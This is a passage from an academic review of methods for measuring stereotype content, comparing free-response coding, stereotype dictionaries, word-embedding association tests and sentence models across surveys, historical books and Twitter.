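| Assertiveness | 14.1 | −0.03 | Determined, lazy |
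| Emotion | 9.3 | −0.10 | Sad, anxious |
| Status | 9.0 | 0.01 | Wealthy, needy |
| Appearance | 7.0 | −0.12 | Fat, attractive |
| Health | 4.8 | −0.22 | Disabled, sick |
| Beliefs | 4.2 | −0.09 | Religious, liberal |
| Deviance | 3.1 | −0.07 | Different, normal |
| Occupation | 3.0 | −0.03 | Doctor, unemployed |
| Other | 2.0 | −0.19 | Daughter, science |
| Social groups | 1.6 | −0.10 | Man, old |
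| Geography | 1.2 | −0.19 | Foreign, Mexican |
| No match | 13.5 | −0.12 | Mr. Rogers, 1234 |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a word can belong to several dictionaries. The shares for the four facets of warmth and competence add up to 64.5%, but because of this overlap, the facets together cover somewhat less.

These results support the SCM, because its four facets are the most common kinds of content. However, a scale limited to those facets would miss emotion, appearance and health, which together account for about a fifth of the answers. As in Fiske's early counts, beliefs came up much less often than warmth.

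The answers were close to neutral overall, but those about ability leaned positive and those about morality leaned negative. Nicolas and colleagues link this to earlier findings that people give special weight to signs of high ability and low morality.

The dictionaries may contribute to this pattern. The morality dictionary has 1,865 words for low morality and only 477 for high, while the ability dictionary has 303 words for low ability and 611 for high. This may reflect English vocabulary, but a dictionary that lists more vices than virtues is likely to match more of the unflattering answers. When respondents in a later study classified their own answers, those about morality were balanced between high and low, though still less favourable than answers on other dimensions. The evidence that moral content is less favourable than ability content therefore seems stronger than the evidence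 that moral content is negative.

### First answers and fast answers

As respondents gave their six answers about a group, they wrote less about ability and status and more about sociability. The odds that an answer concerned ability fell by about 10% with each successive answer, while the odds for sociability rose by about 7%. The odds for morality, assertiveness and beliefs stayed roughly constant.

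In the second study, 250 Americans saw 30 of 87 groups, each twice, and wrote the first word that came to mind as fast as they could. The dictionaries covered 85% of the answers. Ability was now the most common dimension, at 18.0%, while sociability fell to 11.6%. Respondents took an average of 2.93 seconds to start typing a word about ability and 3.11 seconds for one about sociability. The difference was small, and its statistical significance depended on how the researchers analysed the response times.

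Recognising a word is a different task from thinking of one, which may be why these results seem to contradict the experiments in which people recognised words about warmth faster than words about competence. The names of the groups may also explain part of the difference. "Rich" and "homeless" already indicate status, so words about status are easy to think of.

Respondents might also have held back words about warmth because they worried about seeming prejudiced. If so, negative words in general should have come later in the sequence, but Nicolas and colleagues found no such pattern.

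The team repeated the research with participants in Spain and Colombia and found most of the same patterns. The main difference they report is that ability did not become less common in later answers, so the order effect may not hold everywhere.

### Representativeness

Researchers get the representativeness of each dimension by calculating its prevalence separately for each group. Suppose someone describes nurses as "kind", "caring" and "skilled", and doctors as "clever", "skilled" and "kind". The representativeness of warmth is two thirds for nurses and one third for doctors. *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models* treats representativeness as a measure of how strongly a group is linked to a kind of content in memory. Unfavourable words count too, so describing a group as "unassertive" makes competence more representative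 of it.

Ratings and free descriptions also differed for groups other than doctors and nurses. Respondents gave Black and Asian people similar, middling ratings for warmth and competence, but warmth was more representative of what they wrote about Black people, and competence was more representative of what they wrote about Asian people. They rated politicians fairly high on competence but wrote mostly about their lack of warmth. Poor people and obese people received some of the lowest ratings on both dimensions, yet neither dimension was especially representative of what respondents wrote about them. Respondents wrote more about the appearance, health and emotions of these two groups than about those of other groups.

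The most notable content in descriptions of homeless people was emotional, such as "sad" and "desperate". Nicolas and colleagues also report that representativeness improves predictions of attitudes towards groups.

Respondents can give only a few answers, so writing more about warmth leaves less room for competence. A low representativeness score for competence may mean that a respondent had more to say about warmth, not that competence is a weak part of the stereotype. Representativeness also differs from how quickly content comes to mind. In descriptions of Catholics, for example, warmth was more common overall, but competence tended to appear earlier.

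Stereotypes of a single group can differ greatly from the overall pattern. In the French study *As warm as competent, really?*, Sanrey and Yzerbyt (2026) asked 497 psychology students and 667 members of the public to list up to five characteristics that people in general associate with autistic people. Among the students, 27.9% of the answers concerned ability and 26.4% concerned friendliness, their term for sociability. Only 3.9% concerned morality, which was the most common dimension across the 43 American groups. The public's answers were similar, with more about friendliness.

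The same people also rated autistic people on lists of traits and gave morality the highest score of the four facets. But when they described autistic people in their own words, at least 90% of the answers that mentioned morality were negative, often suggesting violence. Sanrey and Yzerbyt conclude that ratings alone overstate how central and how favourable morality is in this stereotype.

Another explanation is that the two measures define morality differently. The traits on the scale were "moral", "sincere" and "honest", while the dictionary's category is much wider and includes violence. Someone who believes that society sees autistic people as both honest and potentially violent could consistently give a high rating and a negative description. The negative figure is also based on few answers about morality, 62 from the students and 91 from the public.

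### How data-driven is the taxonomy?

In Nicolas and colleagues' cluster analysis, which they describe as entirely data-driven, the computer formed the clusters without any list of dimensions, but the researchers chose how many clusters to use and what to call them. The people who named the clusters knew the existing theories and had built the dictionaries, which may be why so many clusters received familiar names. Labels from people who had never heard of the SCM would provide a stronger test.

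The number of clusters chosen can matter a great deal. Nicolas and Caliskan (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models*, applied the same approach to descriptions of groups written by chatbots. Most of their statistical criteria favoured either 2 clusters or 59, and they chose 59 to preserve the variety of content. Two of the 59 grouped words by form rather than meaning, for example words that begin with "un", and another nine mixed several kinds of content.

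Researchers also choose which dimensions go on the final list. The 2022 taxonomy put relatives in the "other" category, while Nicolas and Caliskan (2025), in *What Are Chatbots' Stereotypes About?*, counted family as one of 14 dimensions. According to the 2022 paper, researchers could divide its dimensions further, and other taxonomies are possible.

The dictionaries depend more openly on theory, because the seed words for the best-known dimensions came from existing scales. Any word that WordNet linked to a seed word then counted as evidence for that dimension. The less familiar dimensions are more data-driven in one respect, because the researchers added them after reading answers that did not fit the existing theories. There is therefore strong evidence that people describe groups in terms of health, appearance and emotion, whatever the best names for those categories are. The evidence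 is much weaker on how many dimensions exist and which is most common.

Researchers' judgement matters even more when they use the dictionaries in another language. In *Spontaneous stereotypes*, Caldera and Mosso (2026) asked young Italians for the words people commonly use to describe Southern Italians. They translated the answers into English, ran them through the dictionaries and coded the unmatched words themselves. Of 821 words, 30.2% concerned sociability, 25.3% morality, 22.6% ability and 13.0% assertiveness.

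The most common answer was "terrone", an insult for people from the south, which appeared 92 times. Caldera and Mosso coded it as low ability because it is associated with ignorance, so it makes up about half of the 186 words in the ability category. If they had treated it as a general insult, ability would have made up about 11% of the answers instead of 22.6%. The word clearly belongs in the stereotype, but a respondent who writes it may be expressing contempt more than judging anyone's intelligence.

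### When respondents code their own answers

In the third SSCM study, Nicolas and colleagues asked respondents what they had meant by their own answers. The 402 participants each wrote three answers about six of the 87 groups. They then saw each answer again and chose the category that fitted it best, or "no match". The categories covered both ends of the four facets, and of status and beliefs.

On average, participants assigned 0.24 of their three answers about a group to morality, or 8%. The table compares their coding with the results of the first two studies, in percentages of all answers:

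| Dimension | Clusters (Study 1) | Dictionaries (Study 1) | Dictionaries (Study 2, fast answers) | Respondents' own coding (Study 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 13.0 | 18.5 | 15.3 | 8 |
| Sociability | 14.6 | 16.2 | 11.6 | 15 |
| Ability | 10.9 | 15.7 | 18.0 | 20 |
| Assertiveness | 12.3 | 14.1 | 13.1 | 11 |
| Status | 9.0 | 9.0 | 11.3 | 11 |
| Beliefs | 2.4 | 4.2 | 7.0 | 12 |

Morality was the most common dimension according to the dictionaries in Study 1 and the least common of the six according to the respondents in Study 3. The studies used different groups and tasks, so not every difference in the table comes from the coding. But within Study 3, the dictionaries also found much more morality in the answers than the respondents did.

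Part of the gap arises because a word can count towards several dictionaries, whereas respondents had to pick a single category. The labels for morality, "trustworthy/honest" and "untrustworthy/immoral", were also narrow. The dictionaries count "greedy" as morality, but someone who had called rich people "greedy" might have chosen "unfriendly" or "no match".

Nicolas and colleagues reply that choosing from a list changes how people respond, even when they are classifying their own words. They add that dictionaries give more reproducible results, while self-coding depends on the participants and the instructions. They also note that the list omitted categories such as appearance and deviance. Respondents chose "no match" for about 23% of their answers, and when coded with the dictionaries, more than a third of those answers fell under dimensions missing from the list.

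This explains the high rate of "no match" better than it explains the low rate of morality, since morality was one of the options. A computer's coding can also be reproducible without being accurate, since it will put "setup" under morality every time. Respondents know what they meant by a word, though they may not define morality as psychologists do. Until someone resolves the disagreement, claims that morality is the most common content of stereotypes depend on accepting the dictionaries' broad definition of morality.

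### Bias from the coding tools

The third study also coded answers using embeddings. For each dimension, the researchers averaged the embeddings of a set of typical words, then measured how similar each answer was to that average. Unlike a dictionary, which either includes a word or leaves it out, this method can relate a word to several dimensions to different degrees.

The four facets again had the highest average similarities, between 0.456 and 0.473, compared with 0.317 for health and 0.289 for geography. These figures measure how close the answers are in meaning to each dimension, not the share of answers that mention it. Words that describe people tend to have similar embeddings, so almost any answer will have some similarity to ability or sociability. The ranking may partly reflect how close each dimension is to ordinary words for personality.

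Embeddings can also introduce stereotypes that respondents never expressed. Nicolas and colleagues found that words for social groups, such as "gay", can score as fairly close to morality. They suggest this happens because people on the internet often use moral language about such groups, and use "gay" itself as an insult. If a respondent writes "gay" as a plain description, the computer may code it as moral content because of how other people use the word.

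This is a serious problem for research on stereotypes because the error depends on how society talks about a group, so it will not cancel out across groups as random mistakes might. Stigmatised groups will tend to seem more strongly associated with morality simply because respondents mention their names.

Nicolas and colleagues averaged the results of four embedding models to reduce the influence of any single source. Averaging reduces quirks that only one model has, but not biases the models share, and three of the four had learned from the same large collection of web pages. The researchers also argue that the dictionaries are less vulnerable to bias because they come from published research and from WordNet, which people have checked more carefully, but accept that some bias may remain. They generally recommend using several coding methods alongside rating scales.

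A newer option is to have a language model assign each answer to a category. The model could use context to tell whether "setup" refers to a crime or to equipment, and would not mistake "not friendly" for praise. But language models learn from text full of stereotypes, so researchers would need to check whether the model gives a word the same code for every group. They could do this by giving it answers that differ only in the group's name.

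## Stereotypes in books, news and social media

Besides asking people for free descriptions, researchers can look for stereotypes in text that people wrote for their own reasons, such as novels, newspaper articles and posts on Twitter. Some of this text is much older than the first stereotype surveys, and there is a lot of it. One collection of digitised books contains about 850 billion words. But a word can appear near a group's name for many reasons, and only some involve a stereotype.

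### Association tests

Most of this research uses word embeddings. The simplest test measures whether a word w is closer to one set of attributes, A, than to another, B:

s(w, A, B) = average cosine similarity of w to the words in A − average cosine similarity of w to the words in B

Suppose A contains "kind" and "friendly" and B contains "clever" and "skilled". With invented similarities, the score for "nurse" might be:

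- average for A: (0.50 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.45
- average for B: (0.35 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.30
- score: 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15

The positive score means that "nurse" is closer to the words about warmth than to the words about competence. The score measures only this difference, and "nurse" may be fairly close to both sets, so a positive score does not mean that the text portrays nurses as incompetent.

Researchers can also compare two sets of words, such as caring and technical jobs. They average the scores in each set, subtract one average from the other, and divide by the standard deviation of all the scores. If "nurse" scores 0.15, "midwife" 0.05, "plumber" −0.05 and "engineer" −0.15, the averages are 0.10 and −0.10 and the standard deviation is about 0.112. The effect size is 0.20 / 0.112, or about 1.79 out of a maximum of 2. If all four scores were ten times smaller, the effect size would still be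 1.79. The effect size measures how cleanly the two sets separate, so a large value can come from weak associations.

Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) introduced this method as the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*. *Science* published the work in 2017 as Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan's *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. They modelled the WEAT on the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which times people as they sort words into paired categories. People are usually faster when flowers are paired with pleasant words than when insects are, which suggests that they associate flowers with pleasantness.

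In the 2016 version, the team used an embedding built from 840 billion words of web text and took its word lists from earlier psychological studies. The text produced the same associations as people did:

| Association | Effect size in people (IAT) | Effect size in text (WEAT) |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers are more pleasant than insects | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Musical instruments are more pleasant than weapons | 1.66 | 1.53 |
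| European American names are more pleasant than African American names | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Men's names go with careers, women's with family | 0.72 | 1.81 |

The effect sizes in the two columns cannot be compared, because those in the IAT depend on how much people vary and those in the WEAT depend on how much words vary. The last row therefore does not show that web text is more sexist than the people who took the IAT.

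Gender associations in the embedding also correlated with official statistics. Across 50 occupations, how close an occupation's name was to words for women correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in that occupation in 2015. For first names that both men and women have, such as Kelly and Taylor, closeness to words for women correlated at 0.84 with the percentage of women among people with that name in the 1990 census.

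These correlations show that embeddings contain accurate information about society, but they also make it harder to call an association a stereotype. Most nurses are women, so even a newspaper that reported only facts would print "nurse" near "she" more often than near "he".

The WEAT's resemblance to the IAT can also be misleading. Psychologists use the IAT to study associations that people may not report openly, but writers state many of their views about groups outright. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) argues that the WEAT measures the combined effect of explicit and implicit bias and cannot separate them.

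### Two centuries of text

In *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018) used a separate embedding for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s, based on Google Books and the Corpus of Historical American English. They measured whether each adjective or occupation was closer to the average position of words for women or of words for men. To compare ethnic groups, they used surnames that are common among white, Asian and Hispanic Americans. They could not include Black Americans, who share too many surnames with white Americans.

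They checked the scores against census data and older surveys, with some of the comparisons using an embedding of recent news articles:

| What the embedding scores were compared with | Shared variation |
|---|---|
| Women's share of workers in each occupation, 2015 | 50% |
| Hispanic share of workers in each occupation, 2010 | 28% |
| Asian share of workers in each occupation, 2010 | 6.5% |
| People's ratings of 230 adjectives as typical of men or women, 1977 and 1990 | About 10% or more |
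| Princeton students' stereotypes of Chinese people, 1933 to 1969 | 15% |
| Changes in those stereotypes between 1933 and 1969 | 47% |

Embeddings matched women's jobs much better than they matched the traits people associated with each sex. The last figure is encouraging for historians, but it covers only one of the ten groups in the Princeton studies and at most 15 adjectives.

Garg and colleagues also tested whether the embeddings contained anything beyond facts about employment. They used ratings of how strongly people associated each occupation with men or women, and removed from both these ratings and the embedding scores whatever the actual percentage of women could explain. The remainders correlated at 0.81. Occupations that people rated as more female than their workforce would predict usually also had more female scores than predicted in the news text. This is strong evidence that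 text reflects stereotypes as well as facts, at least for gender and occupation.

In the historical embeddings, the adjectives closest to Asian surnames changed greatly, from words such as "barbaric", "monstrous" and "cruel" in 1910 to words such as "passive", "complacent" and "sensitive" in 1990. From the 1960s onwards, adjectives about competence, such as "intelligent" and "logical", moved closer to words for women, while adjectives about appearance showed no significant trend.

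In *Historical representations of social groups across 200 years of word embeddings*, Charlesworth, Caliskan and Banaji (2022) studied how English-language books published between 1800 and 1999 represented 14 groups, including Black, Irish, old and poor people. They ranked about 600 traits, rather than a few chosen in advance, by how much closer each was to one group than to a contrasting group, for example to poor people than to rich people.

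On average, only 34% of a group's top ten traits were still in its top ten a decade later. But the average valence of those traits showed no significant trend for nine of the 14 groups. For example, the top traits for Black people included "deceitful" and "rebellious" in 1800, and "untidy" and "unruly" in 1950.

At Princeton, by contrast, students' descriptions of African Americans became much more favourable between 1932 and 2007. Charlesworth and colleagues suggest that people's reluctance to say negative things affects surveys more, so indirect measures of text may reveal negativity that respondents hide. This fits the evidence that people leave out unflattering content. However, books and undergraduates are different sources, and a book from the 1990s may repeat an old stereotype because it is about the history of racism.

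The top ten lists may also exaggerate how quickly content changes, because a small shift in similarity can push a trait off the list. Across all available traits, a group's similarities in one decade correlated with those in the next at 0.82 on average, and the correlation between 1800 and 1990 was still 0.52.

Another weakness was that modern raters supplied the valence scores, although a word's tone can change over two centuries. A follow-up study, *Identifying and predicting stereotype change in large-scale language*, estimates valence from the text of each period instead. It uses eight words with stable meanings, such as "excellent" and "bad", to estimate how positive each trait was at the time. The study covers 72 groups between 1900 and 2015 and adds *New York Times* articles and web pages to the two collections of older text.

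According to Kellogg Insight's *How Have Social Stereotypes Changed over the Last Century?* (2023), the follow-up again found that the words changed more than their underlying valence, warmth and competence. In Charlesworth's example, the stereotype of Black Americans went from "lazy" in the 1900s to "helpless" in the 1990s, and both words are negative and suggest incompetence. But calling people "lazy" blames them for their situation, while calling them "helpless" does not. A reader might respond to the first with contempt and to the second with pity, so a stereotype can change in an important way even when its scores stay similar.

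Stereotypes changed more for groups that the texts mentioned often, and less for groups that all the sources described in similar terms, such as fat and disabled people.

### Warmth and competence axes

An association test gives a score for each pair of word sets, but researchers may want to place many words on the same scale. For social class, Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans, in *The Geometry of Culture*, defined an axis with opposites such as "rich" and "poor" and measured where other words fell along it. Fraser, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2021), in *Understanding and Countering Stereotypes*, applied the idea to the stereotype content model, using seed words from Nicolas and colleagues' stereotype dictionaries.

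To make a warmth axis, they averaged the embeddings of warm words such as "friendly", averaged those of cold words, and used the direction from the cold average to the warm one. In a toy embedding with two numbers per word, the warm average might be (5, 2) and the cold average (1, −1). The axis is the difference between them, (4, 3), which has a length of 5. To find a word's position along the axis, multiply the matching numbers, add the products and divide by that length:

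- a word at (3, 1): (4 × 3 + 3 × 1) / 5 = 3
- a word at (−1, −2): (4 × −1 + 3 × −2) / 5 = −2

The first word is therefore warmer. The real calculation has hundreds of numbers per word and handles both axes at once.

The best embedding placed about 85% of 3,159 other dictionary words at the correct end of their axis. The team then used StereoSet, a public dataset of stereotypes that online workers had written about various groups. When they averaged the words for each of 24 groups, 67% of the groups fell in the quadrant that surveys predicted, such as warm and competent for nurses.

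This method could not handle full sentences, in which "never friendly" means the opposite of "friendly". Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi (2022), in *Computational Modeling of Stereotype Content in Text*, instead used sentence embeddings, which represent a whole sentence with a single list of numbers. They put the seed words into a template that began "These people are always". A sentence with only "friendly" gives no information about competence, so they used two words at a time. "Smart and friendly" marked the high end of both dimensions, and "stupid and cruel" the low end.

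The new model gave the correct direction for 95.8% of sentences with "never". Averaging the embeddings of the separate words did so for only 7.7%. For sentences with two adjectives and varied wording, the model found the correct quadrant 78.7% of the time. Its rankings of adjectives correlated with human judgements at 0.87 for warmth and 0.86 for competence, about as closely as the judges agreed with one another. But the judges were the three researchers themselves, and they judged single adjectives, which are much simpler than ordinary writing.

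On StereoSet sentences about 22 groups, the model put 82% of the groups in the predicted quadrant. A program that counted dictionary words put only 45% there, partly because most sentences contained no word from the relevant dictionary. It also made mistakes such as scoring "looks like an evil scientist" as friendly because of the word "like".

As a baseline for these percentages, a program that put every group in the competent but cold quadrant would have scored 55%, because surveys placed 12 of the 22 groups there. The model scored clearly higher than that, and word counting scored lower. The surveys are also an uncertain standard. The team classed researchers as warm and competent in the 2021 paper but as cold and competent in the 2022 paper, because it had relied on different earlier studies.

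StereoSet is also easier than most natural text, because its writers were asked for stereotypes. A model can do well on it without being able to tell whether an ordinary sentence expresses a stereotype.

### Women and older adults on Twitter

In 2022 Fraser and colleagues applied the model to Twitter. They collected over 14 million tweets about women and kept sentences of the form "women are" followed by an adjective, which left 28,229 about women in general. They analysed mothers, feminists, Black women and white women separately. According to *Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings*, earlier embedding studies had mostly treated each group on its own and so could miss stereotypes of subgroups such as Black women.

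The researchers hid each group's name from the model so that any bias it had learned about the name would not affect the score. They then looked for dense clusters of similar scores to find views that many people had expressed.

Tweets described Black women and mothers as more competent than women in general, and feminists and white women as less competent. Surveys often find mixed stereotypes of women, such as the warm but incompetent housewife, but none of the 18 Twitter clusters was clearly high on warmth and low on competence, or the reverse. Half were high on both or low on both, and the rest were neutral on at least one. The clustering may have contributed to this, because many individual sentences had mixed scores but were too spread out to form a cluster.

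A more serious problem is that the model scored sentences as unfavourable even when their writers may well have been sympathetic to the people they described. The largest cluster about women, with 3,117 sentences, was low in both warmth and competence, but many of its sentences reported other people's views, for example that some people think women are inferior. A low-scoring cluster about Black women included tweets pointing out that they are more likely than white women to die in childbirth.

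Scores for favourable sentences can also be misleading. Fraser and colleagues suggest that some tweets calling Black women highly educated were written to counter a stereotype. If so, a high competence score partly reflects the writer's belief that other people think the opposite. The model also rated sentences about women's beauty as high in competence, perhaps because of a bias in the embedding or because people tend to think attractive people are more able.

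For older adults, the researchers compared four names for the group. Each name had one cluster that was low in competence and somewhat low in warmth, mostly about COVID-19 and other hardships. The second cluster depended on the name:

| Name | Sentences | Second cluster |
|---|---|---|
| "Elderly" | 7,840 | Neutral: vaccines and social care |
| "Old folks" | 2,126 | Neutral: going to bed early, enjoying life |
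| "Old people" | 19,812 | Cold and incompetent: rude, annoying |
| "Senior citizens" | 1,705 | Warm: deserving honour and respect |

Searching only for "old people" would turn up a harsher stereotype than searching only for "senior citizens". People who are about to complain may be more likely to choose the blunter term, so the name does not necessarily cause the difference.

Surveys usually find that people see older adults as warm but not very competent. The low warmth on Twitter probably comes more from the pandemic than from judgments of older people's character. The model must place every sentence somewhere on the warmth axis, even if the sentence isn't about warmth, so an unpleasant sentence about deaths in nursing homes may get a low warmth score.

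### How well people and models agree about sentences

Testing models on natural sentences requires human ratings of those sentences. Ayesh, Mohammad and Ousidhoum (2026), in *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text*, released the first such dataset for warmth and competence. It contains 1,633 pairs, each consisting of a social media post and a person or group it mentions. Four to seven people rated each pair from −3 to 3 for competence and for two parts of warmth, sociability and trust. Trust here is close to what other researchers call morality.

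The team then tested six language models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, along with a smaller model they had trained on part of the dataset. The table gives the best result for each dimension. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between raters, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| | Trust | Sociability | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
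| Best model, exact score | 43% | 46% | 36% |
| Best model, within one point | 91% | 92% | 86% |
| Always giving the most common score, within one point | 58% | 67% | 60% |
| Best model, choosing between low, neutral and high | 86% | 83% | 74% |

The models usually got the direction right but not the strength. Human raters had the same difficulty, and all chose the same score in only 3% of cases. Agreement was as low as 0.30 for competence, so there is often no clear correct answer. The newest model in the comparison was GPT-5.2. Later models may do better, but they cannot remove the disagreement between raters.

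The dataset is also less suitable for studying stereotypes than its size suggests, because about 70% of the pairs concern Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump or Barack Obama. Only 494 pairs concern groups (women, religious people, atheists and climate activists). Most of the posts come from a 2016 collection about controversial topics in American politics.

In the posts where the team could check, scores on all three dimensions rose with the writer's support for the target (correlations between 0.61 and 0.71). A model that detected only approval or disapproval would therefore often get the direction right for both warmth and competence. Mixed judgements are a better test of whether a model can distinguish warmth from competence, but only 159 pairs had scores in opposite directions. In one, raters gave a post comparing Trump to Hitler the lowest possible scores for trust and sociability, but 2 for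 competence.

### Associations in print and stereotypes in people's minds

Suppose four people each publish a sentence that puts "lazy" next to the name of a group. The first believes the group is lazy, the second is quoting a politician, the third is arguing that the stereotype is false, and the fourth is being sarcastic. A word embedding will move the group closer to "lazy" in all four cases, although only the first writer holds the stereotype. Sentence models can handle simple negation, but sarcasm remains difficult. Ayesh and colleagues' models often treated sarcastic posts as literal when given examples to learn from.

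Text also overrepresents some people. Google Books contains an estimated 4% to 6% of all books ever published, and few people in 1850 had the chance to publish one. More people can post on Twitter, but researchers rarely know who they are. Posts about feminists, for example, come from both feminists and their opponents. Recent web text may also include writing by AI. Survey researchers can at least report who answered and ask everyone the same question. Fraser and colleagues compared descriptions of ten occupations across different kinds of data, which helps show how much the results depend on the source.

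Writers also leave out what they expect readers to know. Few people write that grandmothers are old, so a very widely shared belief may be rare in print. In North America, writers often mention that a woman is white only when race is the topic, and may just write "women" otherwise. That may explain why so many tweets about "white women" concern racism.

News events can produce associations quickly. Garg and colleagues found that, in the *New York Times*, words related to Islam were closer to words about terrorism than words related to Christianity were, and that the gap grew after the attacks of 1993 and 2001. A newspaper that covers an attack will print these words together even if its journalists don't think Muslims are violent. The coverage could still teach readers to associate Islam with terrorism.

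Words with several meanings cause further errors. "Gay" meant "cheerful" in the early twentieth century, as *A Framework for the Computational Linguistic Analysis of Dehumanization* notes, and "Black" is also a colour. "Patient" was among the top traits for fat people in the 1990s, probably because books discussed patients with obesity. Researchers reduce such errors by using several names for each group. In the study of 72 groups, changes in the meaning of the names did not predict changes in the stereotypes. But some groups have no suitable single word, so *Mechanisms upholding the persistence of stigma across 100 years of historical text* had to treat people with symptoms of bipolar disorder and people who had recovered from it as one group.

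Text is better evidence of the descriptions readers encounter than of what any writer believes, so it is closer to a measure of the cultural stereotype than of a personal one. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues propose that people may absorb prejudice just by learning a language, and that researchers should rule this out before looking for more complicated explanations. Katz and Braly likewise thought that their students had absorbed stereotypes from the culture around them. Embeddings show that the associations exist in text, but not that people learn them from it. To test that, researchers would need to know what people have read and heard, and whether those who have read different things describe groups differently.

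## Direct comparisons of closed and open measures

If a psychologist gives a checklist to one class and blank paper to another, the two classes will usually describe the same group differently. One method may have produced errors, the classes may hold different beliefs, or the students may have answered different questions because their instructions differed. To find out which, the psychologist would have to assign students to a method at random and keep everything else the same, including the group's name, whose view the students report and how many answers they give. Most published comparisons keep only some of these conditions the same.

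### Checklists and free responses

In an early comparison, *A Brief Report on the Methodology of Stereotype Research* (1965), Howard Ehrlich and James Rinehart found that a checklist and an open-ended form produced noticeably different descriptions of the same groups.

Marín found a similar mismatch, but a different group of students had completed each measure. Although both groups came from the same university, differences between them may explain some of the mismatch.

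The name used for a group can also affect how people rate it. Marín asked about seven groups, including both Chicanos and Mexican Americans, two names for much the same population. The hundred students also rated the groups on Osgood's semantic differential. They evaluated Mexican Americans more favourably than Chicanos, but did not rate them as more potent or active. If one study asked about Chicanos and another about Mexican Americans, a difference between their results could easily be mistaken for an effect of the method.

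*Use of Free Responses and Cluster Analysis to Determine Stereotypes* (Niemann, Rozelle and colleagues, 1994) compared checklists with free responses for eight groups. A large percentage of the free responses were physical descriptions. Respondents also described men and women of the same ethnic group differently. The Princeton surveys asked about whole ethnic groups, so they could not have found this difference whatever words they listed.

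Niemann and colleagues' respondents also used many different words, few of which came up often. People can express the same belief in different words, so this variety doesn't necessarily mean they disagreed. Suppose ten people all think a group is intelligent. Asked to describe the group in their own words, four write "smart", three write "clever" and three write "bright", so only 40% use the most common word. On a checklist where "intelligent" is the only word with that meaning, all ten tick it and measured agreement is 100%.

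Some of the agreement Katz and Braly found must have arisen because students with roughly similar ideas had to express them in the same 84 words. Clustering free responses by meaning makes the comparison between closed and open measures fairer, but it can also merge responses that mean different things, such as "smart" in the sense of quick-witted and "smart" in the sense of well dressed.

In a second study, Niemann and colleagues found that each of a person's answers predicted the others better in free responses than on a checklist. They suggest that free responses may therefore reflect more automatic thinking. Another explanation is that each answer reminds the respondent of the next. Someone who has written "tall" may then think of "athletic", even when thinking carefully, whereas on a checklist the researcher sets the order of the words.

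### Asking the same people in different ways

Researchers can rule out differences between samples by having the same people use both methods. In *The effects of social class and gender cues*, McDonaugh asked white respondents to come up with traits for one group and estimate what percentage of its members had each trait. The respondents also estimated this percentage for every trait on a long list, and rated how good or bad each trait was.

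Respondents who were told only a group's race evaluated Black people and white people equally, and mildly favourably. McDonaugh told other respondents the group's class and gender as well. Knowing the class removed or greatly weakened the racial differences in traits connected with class, such as "poor" and "ambitious". But respondents still saw Black people as more violent, criminal and obnoxious than white people of the same class.

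The equal overall scores therefore concealed hostile content. The results also suggest that people who read only "Black people" assume a social class, which fits Fiske and colleagues' finding that Americans see Black professionals and poor Black people very differently. Two methods may produce different results because they lead respondents to think of different members of a group. For instance, a list that includes "poor" and "wealthy" might make respondents think about class when an open question would not.

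Nicolas and colleagues had 400 respondents write free descriptions before showing them any scales, so the scales could not suggest answers. Across the 43 groups, warmth averaged above the midpoint in the ratings but below the corresponding midpoint in the free descriptions. The team saw no sign in this result that people censor free descriptions more than ratings, but warned that the midpoints may be arbitrary.

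The midpoint of a scale from "not at all" to "extremely" friendly stands for moderate friendliness, while the midpoint for the free descriptions stands for an even balance of warm and cold words. Someone who thinks bankers are more than moderately friendly, but mentions only their greed, will be above the first midpoint and below the second without contradiction. The instructions also differed. Respondents wrote whatever came to mind about a group but rated how society views it, so even the same person was answering two different questions.

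In *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, Ostrow and Lopez (2025) asked the same 97 people about seven gender and sexuality groups in three formats. For each group, participants answered a rating question, chose the most descriptive term from a list of twenty, and gave their own keywords. Their answers served as a baseline for testing language models. The results were mostly consistent across formats. In all three, participants linked women with warmth and men with competence. They were most negative about nonbinary people when choosing from the list, and their keywords for nonbinary and bisexual people included "confused" and "lost".

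Gay men were an exception. Participants rated them slightly higher on warmth than on competence, but chose terms about competence slightly more often than terms about warmth. This could easily be chance. If 52 people chose a term about competence and 45 chose one about warmth, four people switching would reverse the result. The two tasks also require different judgements. A participant might rate gay men higher for "warm" than for "confident", but choose "confident" as the more distinctive description.

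The keywords added content that the other two formats could not record, such as "normal" and "natural" for heterosexual people. Participants also called minority groups "brave" and "resilient". Ostrow and Lopez classified these words as competence, but noted that they also allude to a history of discrimination. A high competence score based on "brave" therefore has a different meaning from one based on "skillful".

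Researchers cannot be sure what respondents have already heard about a well-known group. McTiernan avoided this problem by showing 193 Canadian sea cadets a documentary about the Orkney Islanders, who live off the coast of Scotland. One version of the film described the islanders as thinking highly of Canadians, another described them as having a very low opinion of Canadians, and a third did not mention their opinion of Canadians. A week later, the cadets described the islanders on both a free-response form and a checklist.

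Cadets who had heard that the islanders liked Canadians gave more favourable and more varied descriptions than those who had heard the opposite, and agreed more about which traits were typical. The remaining cadets fell in between on everything McTiernan measured. A group that respondents know only from the experiment is good for comparing methods, because the researcher can check each description against what they were told.

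### Southern Italians in words and ratings

Caldera and Mosso had 245 Italians aged 18 to 35, about 42% of them from the south, describe Southern Italians using an open measure and then a closed one. Participants first wrote down common words for people from the south. They then rated how most people in their society see Southern Italians compared with Northern Italians, using twelve pairs of opposites such as "cold" and "warm". On a scale from 1 to 5, the average ratings were 4.45 for sociability, 2.87 for assertiveness, 2.72 for morality and 2.16 for ability.

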